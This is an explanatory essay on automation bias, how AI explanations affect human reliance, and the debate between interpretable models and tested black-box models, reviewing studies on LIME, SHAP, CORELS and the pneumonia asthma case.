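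Automation bias is a form of misuse in which people follow an automated recommendation without consulting other evidence, or even when they know of evidence against it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes resulting harms that range from false legal accusations to death. An institution can make a similar mistake, as Britain's Post Office did when it prosecuted branch managers based on its faulty Horizon accounting system. The term "automation bias" applies only when people have other evidence available, so it does not cover a clerk who has only a credit score, though he may still be wrong to rely on it.

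### Calibrated trust

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on why people rely on automation inappropriately. In one example, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. In another, workers at some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

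Trusting a system is different from relying on it. An operator may trust a system but not use it because switching it on takes too long. Trust matters most when a system is too complex for anyone to understand fully, since people then need some other way to decide when to rely on it.

A person's trust can be calibrated to a system's overall ability without reflecting differences between cases. Lee and See called sensitivity to these differences resolution. Suppose a credit score is correct for 95 per cent of salaried applicants and 60 per cent of self-employed ones. If four in five applicants are salaried, the score is correct for 88 per cent overall. A loan officer who trusts it to that extent for everyone will trust it slightly too little for salaried applicants and far too much for self-employed ones. Separate accuracy figures for the two groups could prevent this mistake.

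People can base their trust in a system on how well it performs, how it works, or what it was designed to do. Explanations mostly describe how it works. But Lee and See also found that trust responds to things with no obvious link to a system's abilities. Readers trusted a research article more if it came with a formal photograph of its author, and pilots were more likely to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures. An explanation might therefore increase trust just by looking thorough.

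Their first recommendation was "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust." They also suggested that a simpler, less capable system might sometimes produce better results than a more capable one, if people could tell more easily when to rely on it. Researchers have since tested whether seeing how a model works helps people judge when to rely on it.

### Transparent models and large mistakes

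*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model multiplied each feature of an apartment by a fixed weight and added the results. It used either eight features or only two, floor area and number of bathrooms. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw the model as a black box. All participants saw the same facts about each apartment and the same predictions, so the researchers could attribute differences in behaviour to how they had presented the model.

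The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including some who worked without a model. They practiced on ten apartments, learning the actual prices, and then estimated the prices of twelve more. The last two had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, even though the model was more accurate than they were and following it would have helped them. On the two unusual apartments, people who could see how the model worked were less likely to correct its mistakes.

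The researchers suspected that the extra information had distracted people from the apartments, and two later results support this. When participants made their own estimate before seeing the model, those shown its workings corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When the researchers added a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, the disadvantage of transparency almost disappeared.

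The participants saw the model's actual computation, so an unfaithful explanation cannot account for the result. An accurate table of weights can still distract people from the case it is supposed to help them with. The participants were members of the public, and a valuer who used the same table every day might find it less distracting. The experiments are also not evidence against showing the weights to a regulator, whose job is to look for patterns such as the points for gender in the Finnish score.

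### Explanations and joint decisions

Many earlier studies had found that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI alone would have done better still in the studies they reviewed. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1 per cent of the time alone and 74.6 per cent with an AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time. When an AI is that much more accurate than its users, almost anything that makes them accept more of its advice will look helpful.

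Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, given as highlighted words in a review or written reasons for an LSAT answer.

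In every condition, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI did alone. But explanations did not help significantly more than showing the AI's confidence did. They often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the effects nearly cancelled out. In a pilot study, also highlighting words that supported the other answer made people somewhat less likely to accept bad advice.

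### When acceptance rises and accuracy falls

An example shows how explanations can make people more willing to accept advice but worse at the task. Suppose that an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases. Assume also that rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right answer and rejecting right advice always leads to a wrong one, as in any choice between two options, such as whether a student will pass or fail.

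| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (out of 80) | 78 | 80 |
| Wrong advice accepted (out of 20) | 16 | 19 |
| Total advice accepted | 94 | 99 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 4 | 1 |
| Correct decisions | 78 + 4 = 82 | 80 + 1 = 81 |

Explanations lead the user to accept more good advice, which adds two correct decisions, but also more bad advice, which results in three more errors. Accuracy falls from 82 to 81, yet a company that measured only acceptance would report a success. If the user accepted all the advice, accuracy would fall to 80, the AI's accuracy without the user.

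This user already accepted 78 of the 80 right answers, so at most two of the five additional acceptances could have been improvements. Someone who accepted only 50 would gain much more from trusting the AI. "Increasing trust" is therefore a bad goal unless the designer knows that users are rejecting good advice. An explanation should help users tell good advice from bad. In the example it made them worse at this, since the share of wrong advice they accepted rose from 80 to 95 per cent, while the share of right advice rose only from 97.5 to 100. If wrong advice leads to more serious mistakes, such as giving a patient a dangerous drug, the loss could be much larger than one decision in a hundred.

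Davis, Sealy and colleagues (2020), in *Measure Utility, Gain Trust*, traced the emphasis on trust to developers who wanted people to adopt their systems. The MYCIN team had also seen explanation partly as a means of persuasion. Davis and colleagues called designing explanations to maximise trust a form of "metric hacking". They recommended giving the same task to one group with the explanation and another without it, and measuring how well each group does. They also wanted the machine tested alone, because it might do better without a person.

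### Making people think first

If people accept explained advice without examining it, one remedy is to prompt them to think analytically. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested features designed to do this, called "cognitive forcing functions", such as requiring a decision before showing the AI's recommendation. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), they reported that these features significantly reduced overreliance compared with explanations alone.

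They also found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and liked it. A firm that chooses the design its users say they prefer may therefore end up with worse decisions. The features mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, so they may do less for users inclined to accept advice without examining it.

The result fits the apartment experiment in which people made their own estimates first. It also supports the design of ONCOCIN, which required physicians to enter their own plan first.

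### Explanations written by language models

Most explanations in these earlier experiments were weights, highlighted words or short texts written by experts. Language models can now write a fluent explanation for any recommendation, right or wrong. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, warned that convincing but poor explanations can combine with automation bias to produce wrong decisions. In one of their invented examples, which resembles the Finnish case, a bank tells a rejected applicant that she would have got a loan with a higher income, a longer time in her job and a smaller request, but withholds that she would also have got it if she were a man.

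*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how explanations from a language model affect decisions. The 320 participants each made 20 predictions, either about whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and some also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

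No style of explanation made a significant difference to accuracy. People who read neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than those who saw only its prediction. In an exploratory analysis, explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, much as in the worked example. The extremely persuasive explanations did not significantly increase reliance, perhaps because readers found them unconvincing.

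GPT-4o was an old model by the time the results appeared. The researchers generated explanations with newer models and did not expect the pattern to change much, but they did not test those explanations on people.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that the effect depends on the task. They first asked 27 people to work out the missing panel in visual patterns. Accuracy rose from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent when people saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same, at 48.8 per cent, when they saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation. In a second puzzle study, with 100 people, neither explanations nor the AI's estimated probabilities significantly improved on showing its answer alone.

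The third study gave LSAT questions to 80 people, 20 in each group. The researchers chose questions so that the AI, ChatGPT-5, was right on six out of ten.

| What people saw | Agreed with right advice | Corrected wrong advice | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
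| Answer and the AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

With the AI's own explanations, people accepted more good advice and corrected more bad advice. They were the only group to beat the AI's 60 per cent accuracy. The expert explanations came from Bansal and colleagues' experiment, so the better result may be due to better explanations. An LSAT question also contains everything needed to answer it, which probably helps because readers can check each step of an explanation against the text. A verbal description of a visual pattern may be harder to check.

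The groups were small, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. Even the best group failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes. But the result is a counterexample to the claim that explanations only make people more compliant.

### What the combined studies show

The largest synthesis so far is by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*. They used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI, and expressed the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. But in the 171 of 1,955 results that allowed a comparison with the AI by itself as well, the combination did worse, by 0.35, than whichever of the two was better alone.

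People gained more over working alone in studies where the AI gave an explanation. This is more encouraging than the older experiments, but it does not show that the explanations caused the gain, because the studies also differed in other ways and the analysis was exploratory. If the AI was better than the people using it, explanations could also have helped just by making people accept more of its advice, an objection Bansal and colleagues raised to earlier research. Results were better on both comparisons when the task was divided between the person and the AI, so it may often be more useful to give each a separate part of the work than to have the person review all the AI's answers.

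Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, offered a reason explanations so often fail. They re-examined the 74 studies from an earlier meta-analysis by Vaccaro's team, which mostly covered older kinds of AI. Only ten had conditions in which participants were told the correct answer after each case. Without this feedback, people had little chance to learn when the AI's explanations indicated good advice.

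In studies with explanations but no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. In studies with both, they did better by 0.3, but plausible values ranged from −0.18 to 0.48, so there may have been no benefit. None of the studies compared the same task with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern. Marusich and colleagues told people after each choice whether they had been right, and explanations still did not improve accuracy, so feedback is not always enough, at least over 20 decisions.

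Many workplaces cannot provide such quick feedback. A lender may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. Twenty-minute experiments cannot show how years of relying on an AI affect people's own judgement, which was Bainbridge's main concern. Her proposal for regular manual work could help with both problems. If loan officers decided some randomly chosen cases without seeing the score, they would stay in practice, and the lender could compare their decisions with the scores for the loans it made.

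## Explaining machine-learning models, 2015 to 2026

MYCIN could display a rule when a physician typed WHY, because a person had written that rule. A neural network has only weights, which are numbers it learned from examples, and usually no single weight corresponds to a reason. A full trace of the network's computation would be faithful, but it would be no use to a physician because it would be a very long list of multiplications and additions.

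Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, ran into this problem in 1991 while teaching a Humvee to drive itself. Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?* describes how he steered for a few minutes while a network connected to a camera learned to associate each view with his movements, then let the network steer. It drove well until the vehicle approached a bridge and swerved, and he had to grab the wheel. He had no rule to look up, so he tested the network's responses to many different images, much as Ashby's engineer would have done. He found that it had been using the grass beside the road to determine the road's direction, which didn't work at the bridge.

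Research on explanation revived in 2016. Beaudouin and colleagues attribute this to the spread of many-layered networks, the European Union's new data protection law and demand from industries where failures are dangerous. Researchers have followed two main approaches. Some build interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to follow the actual computation. Others leave the model as it is and use a second method to produce a post-hoc explanation of what it did.

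### The asthma rule

The best-known argument for interpretable models comes from an American project of the mid-1990s. Its researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of patients they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted features. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing would score 0.5.

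The researchers were also testing a less accurate program that learned readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. In AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the computer scientist Rich Caruana recalls that when the team asked the project's doctors about this rule, they thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals considered asthma so dangerous in pneumonia patients that they usually sent those who had it straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that had lowered these patients' risk.

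An ordinary accuracy test could not have revealed the danger. The asthmatics in the test data had received the same intensive care, so a model that rated them as low-risk predicted their survival correctly.

The team could have corrected the neural network for asthma, for example by retraining it without asthmatic patients, but they decided not to use it because they could not tell what else it had learned. If pregnant women had also received especially careful treatment, the network might have rated them as low-risk too. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same thing about asthma, but anyone could see the weight responsible and change it.

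In 2015 Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. They used a generalised additive model, which learns a separate curve for each feature and adds up the results:

risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(temperature) + …

Their version also included ten terms for pairs of features, such as age and cancer. The curves can take almost any shape, but a doctor can look at each one on a graph. A score of about −2.2 corresponds to a 10 per cent risk of death. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least one point, and one point would raise a patient's risk from 10 per cent to about 23 per cent.

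This model had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.849 for boosted trees, 0.846 for a random forest (both of which combine many decision trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression. It had also learned the asthma pattern, which the researchers could fix by deleting or redrawing the term. They also noticed, as the 1990s project had not, that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain seemed to lower the risk, perhaps for the same reason.

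The graphs were useful because somebody with medical knowledge looked at them and found something odd. Doctors could have missed a false pattern that matched their expectations. Redrawing a curve also requires judging how high it should go, and the data could not show how asthmatics would have fared without intensive care. Whether the pattern is a mistake depends on the model's purpose. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, said the unrepaired model was good for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under existing care.

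A model can also have a readable form and still be too big to read. For a second problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, Caruana and colleagues' model had more than 4,000 terms. They did not try to examine all of them and showed only the six that added most to the risk of each of three patients. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of the field, calls additive models highly interpretable only if they are simple enough, and harder to interpret with many possible outcomes than with two.

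### LIME: a simple model near one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a post-hoc method called LIME that can explain one output of any model without looking inside it. To explain how a model classified an email, LIME works as follows:

1. It treats the email as a list of words, each either present or absent.
2. It makes thousands of altered copies by removing words at random.
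3. It runs the model on every copy and records the output.
4. It gives each copy a weight, π, which is larger for copies that are more like the original.
5. It fits a simple formula, g, that adds up the effects of a few words, ten for instance. The fit makes the total of π × (f − g)² as small as possible, where f is the model's output for a copy and g is the formula's.

The effects in the simple formula are the explanation, which is meant to be accurate only near the original input. Suppose a model's output is the square of a number. Near 1, the output rises about twice as fast as the number, while near 3 it rises about six times as fast. Neither rate describes the whole curve, so the explanation can depend on how large a range around the input the user chooses.

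Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a model that sorted newsgroup messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. The model was right 94 per cent of the time on messages it had not seen. LIME showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. That word appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The model's accuracy fell to 57.3 per cent on web pages about religion. After the researchers removed many of the misleading words and retrained it, its accuracy fell to 88.6 per cent on the newsgroup messages but rose to 69 per cent on the web pages.

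This is good evidence for post-hoc methods. As in the asthma case, the test data had the same flaw as the training data, so a high score hid the problem. This time the researchers found it without making the model readable.

They also checked whether LIME was faithful by applying it to readable models that used at most ten features for any case, so they already knew which features each model used. LIME found more than 90 per cent of them. But they acknowledged that LIME would fail for some models. For example, it explains how a model classifies a photograph by greying out patches. If a model labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, no list of patches can explain that, since the tone covers the whole image.

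### SHAP: dividing credit between features

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which applies a rule from game theory for sharing a payment between people who earned it together. Each person's share is the average amount they would add on joining the group, taken over every order in which the people could have joined. These averages are known as Shapley values.

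Suppose a model has two features, A and B. Its output is 0.2 with neither, 0.5 with only A, 0.4 with only B, and 0.9 with both.

| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 |

A receives 0.4 and B receives 0.3. Together they account for the whole increase from 0.2 to 0.9.

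Without A, the output would fall by 0.5, from 0.9 to 0.4, although a reader might expect it to fall by only the 0.4 that SHAP attributes to A. On their own, A adds 0.3 and B adds 0.2. The two features add another 0.2 when they occur together, and SHAP gives half of this to each. The explanation does not show that the features interact.

For a model with M features, the credit for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ].

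The sum covers every set S of the other features, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee showed that this is the only way of adding up credits that meets three conditions. The credits must account for the whole output, a missing feature must get no credit, and a feature's credit must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination. With 30 features there are more than a billion combinations, so software usually estimates the credits from a sample. Martens and colleagues warn that two runs of the software on the same refused loan can therefore list different features as important.

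The theorem also does not define what it means for a feature to be missing. Most models cannot run with a missing value, so SHAP has to fill it in. Suppose a lender's model uses only feature A, and feature B always has the same value as A. The model's average output is 0.2, and its output for one applicant is 0.6.

Lundberg and Lee define the output for an incomplete set of features as the average over cases that share the known values. Under this definition, knowing B is as informative as knowing A, so each gets a credit of 0.2, although the model ignores B. As a shortcut, they suggest assuming that features are independent. The software then fills in A with values from randomly chosen applicants, regardless of their B. This correctly gives the full 0.4 to A and nothing to B, but it runs the model on combinations that never occur in practice. A lender could therefore produce two different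 SHAP explanations of the same refusal, only one of which would mention B.

### Testing whether explanations are faithful

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network. They replaced the network's weights with random numbers, which erased everything it had learned, and made the maps again. Maps from a method called Guided Backpropagation hardly changed. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using a trained model. Two other methods, simple gradients and GradCAM, passed the test.

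*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of such tests depend on the task. On tasks designed so that the network had to use one object in an image and ignore another, Guided Backpropagation also passed. A method that fails the original test may therefore still be useful for some tasks, but the 2018 result remains a good reason not to judge a map by how sensible it looks.

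Explanations can also be deliberately deceptive. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) demonstrated attacks on both methods. According to *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026), these attacks can make LIME and SHAP produce arbitrary explanations. This matters most when the organisation supplying the explanation has something to hide.

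When nobody is trying to manipulate their results, LIME and SHAP detect features that models use. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) tested this on six models by deleting the five features that SHAP ranked highest. This changed the predicted probabilities by an average of 18.3 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for five random features. Deletion can create unrealistic inputs, but the gap was almost as large when the researchers repeated the test and kept every yes-or-no feature at either yes or no.

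Ranking the features correctly is harder. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared SHAP's and LIME's rankings with the features' effects on many models of about equal accuracy. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than random, SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71 for house prices, but only 0.29 and 0.31 for wine quality, where the features are closely related. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) found that, inside language models, SHAP was moderately good at identifying which features mattered but not at telling which way they pushed the output.

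Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, applied SHAP and LIME to an additive model whose terms they could read, so they could compare the explanations with an exact answer. With 500 samples, SHAP ordered about 94 per cent of feature pairs correctly. LIME ordered about 81 per cent correctly and did not improve with more samples. Only about six of its top ten features belonged there. LIME did better in 2016, but on a different test. Ribeiro and colleagues asked which few features a model had used for one case, while Bin Tareaf and colleagues combined many explanations into a ranking for the whole model, which is not LIME's main purpose.

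These results suggest that post-hoc explanations are good enough to help a developer look for suspicious features, since the developer can then test those features directly. They are less suitable as the official reason for refusing an application, because the applicant usually cannot check them.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that where a mistake could seriously harm someone, people should build interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. She pointed out that a simplified account of a model cannot match it everywhere, since if it did, nobody would need the original. An account that agrees with the model in 90 per cent of cases is wrong in the other 10 per cent, and the person who receives it does not know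 which.

An explanation can also predict a model's outputs correctly but give the wrong reasons. Rudin's example was COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. ProPublica journalists built a simple model of the scores, with race as one of its inputs, then accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replied that COMPAS might use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. The journalists' model could therefore match the scores fairly well without describing how COMPAS calculates them.

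Rudin's argument is strong against explanations that rely on a simplified copy of a whole model, but some post-hoc explanations are exactly true. If a lender reruns its model with only the applicant's gender changed, and the refusal becomes an approval, the lender knows that the model's decision depended on gender. Rudin objected that such explanations still do not help people combine a score with information the model lacks. For example, COMPAS does not take into account how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for this themselves, and she suspected that many did not know about the omission.

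She also thought complicated scores make mistakes more likely. COMPAS requires more than 130 pieces of information. If staff mistype 1 per cent of them, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one error.

As an alternative, she offered a complete model that fits in a few lines. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if that person is:

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or
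- of any age with more than three previous offences.

It predicts no arrest for anyone else. A program called CORELS found this list by searching for the smallest value of

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list of rules was about as accurate as COMPAS.

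This comparison tells us little about neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin thought it would be an interpretable model if the company published it. It does show that secrecy and 130 questions did not make the predictions better. The short list also uses sex, as the Finnish credit score did, but anyone can see this and object to it.

Rudin had a more general reason to expect good interpretable models to exist. Many different models often fit a limited dataset about equally well, and she called these the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest run by the company FICO, the organisers told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered an interpretable model, which performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

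She acknowledged that interpretable models can take more computing time and expertise, and that companies may earn less from a formula anyone can copy. She therefore suggested a law banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

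### Do interpretable models cost accuracy?

Rudin called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, at least for data with meaningful features, such as age or income. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites earlier work by the statistician David Hand that partly supports her claim. He found that simple models often had more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones. Even a gap of less than 10 per cent, however, could matter a great deal in a hospital.

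In one of the best recent comparisons, Bin Tareaf and colleagues trained ten kinds of model to identify which of 442,067 people in an American health survey had had a heart attack. Two of the models were tabular foundation models, large networks that can make predictions from a new table of data without further training. On the main set of features, every model had an AUC between 0.8395 and 0.8440. The interpretable additive model scored 0.8430 and took 0.1 seconds to process 88,413 people, while the most accurate foundation model took about 19 minutes.

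The choice of data affected scores much more than the choice of model. Earlier studies had reported scores of about 0.89, but their data included whether a person had already been diagnosed with heart disease or had a chest scan. Removing these two facts lowered every model's score by about 0.05, roughly eleven times the gap between the best and worst models.

The additive model also missed a larger share of heart attacks among women than among men, a gap of about 13 percentage points. Deleting the terms that involved sex still left a gap of about 4 points, because other features carried some of the same information. The researchers reduced it to 1 point by editing the model further. Interpretability helped them see where the gap came from, but they did about as well at reducing it in a black-box model, using standard methods that don't require anyone to read the model.

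On other datasets, simple interpretable models perform worse than black boxes. *XNNTab* (2025) compares black boxes with simple interpretable models and with a neural network designed to be interpretable. The table gives results for three of the paper's seven datasets, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Model | CR | CO | GE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression (interpretable) | 0.701 | 0.476 | 0.224 |
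| Decision tree (interpretable) | 0.645 | 0.844 | 0.448 |
| XNNTab (interpretable) | 0.700 | 0.878 | 0.634 |
| XGBoost (black box) | 0.716 | 0.942 | 0.638 |

On CR, logistic regression was nearly as good as the black box. On GE, both simple models did far worse, and only the new network came close. On CO, every interpretable model was clearly worse than the black box.

Interpretable versions of newer models may reduce the loss of accuracy further. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) modified a foundation model so that users can see how much weight it gives to each known example. Average accuracy over 55 datasets was 82.9 per cent, against 83.1 per cent for the original, and the difference was not statistically significant. The modified model is interpretable in a more limited way than Rudin's list of rules. A refused applicant could find out which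 earlier borrowers had counted most, but a neural network still determines which borrowers are similar.

It is also hard to know in advance which interpretable model to use. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. Additive models and a method that searches for formulas were usually best at predicting numbers. No method was consistently best at sorting cases into two groups, as a lender does, and the characteristics of the data did not reliably indicate which would perform best. Methods that look for very small models also took much longer to train. The study did not include black boxes, so it measures how hard it is to find a good interpretable model, not how much accuracy is lost by using one.

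Nearly all of this evidence comes from tables of data. In Scientific American's 2016 article, computer scientists objected that transparent methods might work well on facts already extracted from raw data but were worse at perception, the task of extracting them. Pomerleau's network had this harder task because its inputs were camera images, in which a single pixel has no meaning of its own.

Rudin's alternative to black-box models was a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs, such as the head of a particular sparrow. It was about as accurate as the black-box networks it was adapted from. A person can see which head the network matched, but not necessarily which features it treated as similar, so the comparison is still partly opaque. Others defend using unexplained models that have passed thorough tests.

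For tables of data, the results support Rudin's weaker proposal. Interpretable models sometimes match the accuracy of black boxes, but an organisation has to try them to find out. The stronger proposal would also require someone to decide what counts as equally accurate. Bin Tareaf and colleagues chose a margin of 0.005 before they began, and their additive model was within it. A regulator would have to set a margin for each use, because a difference that is negligible in a telephone survey might matter in an intensive care unit.

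## The case for relying on tested performance, 2018 to 2026

Some researchers share Rudin's doubts about post-hoc explanations but would judge black boxes by how well they perform in tests rather than replace them with interpretable models. Shen's *Trust in AI* (2022) pointed out that doctors already rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and that patients who keep checking their pulse after getting a pacemaker gradually learn to trust the device.

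### Relying on other people's reasons

In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a rational person can believe something without having the evidence for it. His argument has three steps, illustrated here with a drug:

1. An expert has good reasons to believe that the drug is safe.
2. A layperson has good reasons to believe that the expert has such reasons, although she does not know what they are and might not understand them.
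3. The layperson therefore has good reasons to believe that the drug is safe.

Anyone who rejects the third step has to call most educated belief irrational, including much of what scientists believe. Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. He concluded that it is sometimes more rational to defer to an expert than to think for oneself. This describes most people's dependence on technology better than Winner's comparison with religion does.

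Hardwig's argument does not transfer directly to a neural network. In his examples, people have the evidence, even if it is spread among 99 of them. When a network marks an X-ray as cancerous, perhaps nobody can say what the evidence was, so the first step of his argument fails. Defenders of black boxes need a substitute for the expert's reasons.

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek offered one in "Grounds for Trust" (2018), which is mainly about computer simulations. They started from reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, whether or not the believer can say how the process works. Their version, computational reliabilism, lists four kinds of evidence that a computer process is reliable:

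- checks that the program correctly carries out its design and that its results match the world,
- tests of whether the results hold up when somebody varies the assumptions,
- the history of successes and failures with similar methods, and
- the judgement of experts in the field.

In 2021 Durán and the ethicist Karin Jongsma applied this to medical AI. They argued that, with enough evidence of this kind, a physician can be justified in believing a diagnosis that nobody can explain. But they did not think this was enough to justify acting on the diagnosis, because the right treatment also depends on things like what the patient wants.

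This is best read as an argument that people need not be able to follow each result. It is not quite an argument for trusting a completely opaque system, since experts who check a design or judge its assumptions have to know something about how the system works.

### Medicines and surgeons

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that medicine already relies on treatments that doctors cannot fully explain, because they have evidence that the treatments work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they still do not fully know why lithium steadies the mood of people with bipolar disorder. London also argued that theories about how a treatment works are often wrong, so a convincing mechanism is a poor substitute for a trial. In the 1980s, for example, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs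 that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting this to prevent deaths. When researchers ran a large trial, more patients died on two of the drugs than on a placebo.

London concluded that insisting on explanations at the expense of accuracy would hold AI to a standard not applied to the rest of medicine and would harm patients.

The comparison is strongest for AI systems that researchers have tested as they test drugs, by randomly assigning patients to treatment with or without the system. Many evaluations only check a model's predictions against old records, and a check of that kind could not have exposed the pneumonia model's mistake about asthma. A randomised trial could have exposed it, but only after some patients with asthma had been sent home and died.

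In February 2020 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, illustrated the argument with a hypothetical case on Twitter. A cancer patient can choose between an AI surgeon that cannot explain how it works but cures 90 per cent of patients and a human surgeon who cures 80 per cent. Hinton asked whether the AI surgeon should be illegal.

A ban would mean 100 fewer cures for every 1,000 patients, which is hard to defend. Even Rudin's proposed law might not require such a ban, since it would prohibit a black box only if an equally accurate interpretable model existed. Hinton's example is therefore a good objection to demanding explanations even when that means fewer cures, but not to requiring people to look for an interpretable alternative first.

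Hinton also stipulated the cure rates, which in practice somebody has to measure. A trial would need about 200 patients per surgeon to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference this large. The averages may also hide what matters to a particular patient. Suppose that one patient in ten has a rare tumour, and that the AI cures 96 per cent of common tumours and 36 per cent of rare ones. Its overall rate is then

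0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 36% = 90%.

If the human surgeon cures 80 per cent of both kinds of tumour, patients with the rare kind should choose the human. To make this choice, they need separate results for their kind of tumour, but they don't need to know how the AI works.

### Shen's definition of trust

Max Shen, a researcher at the biotechnology company Genentech, tried to state the argument almost as a proof. According to the subtitle of his paper *Trust in AI*, interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust, while "black-box interaction", the ability to run a model at will, is both.

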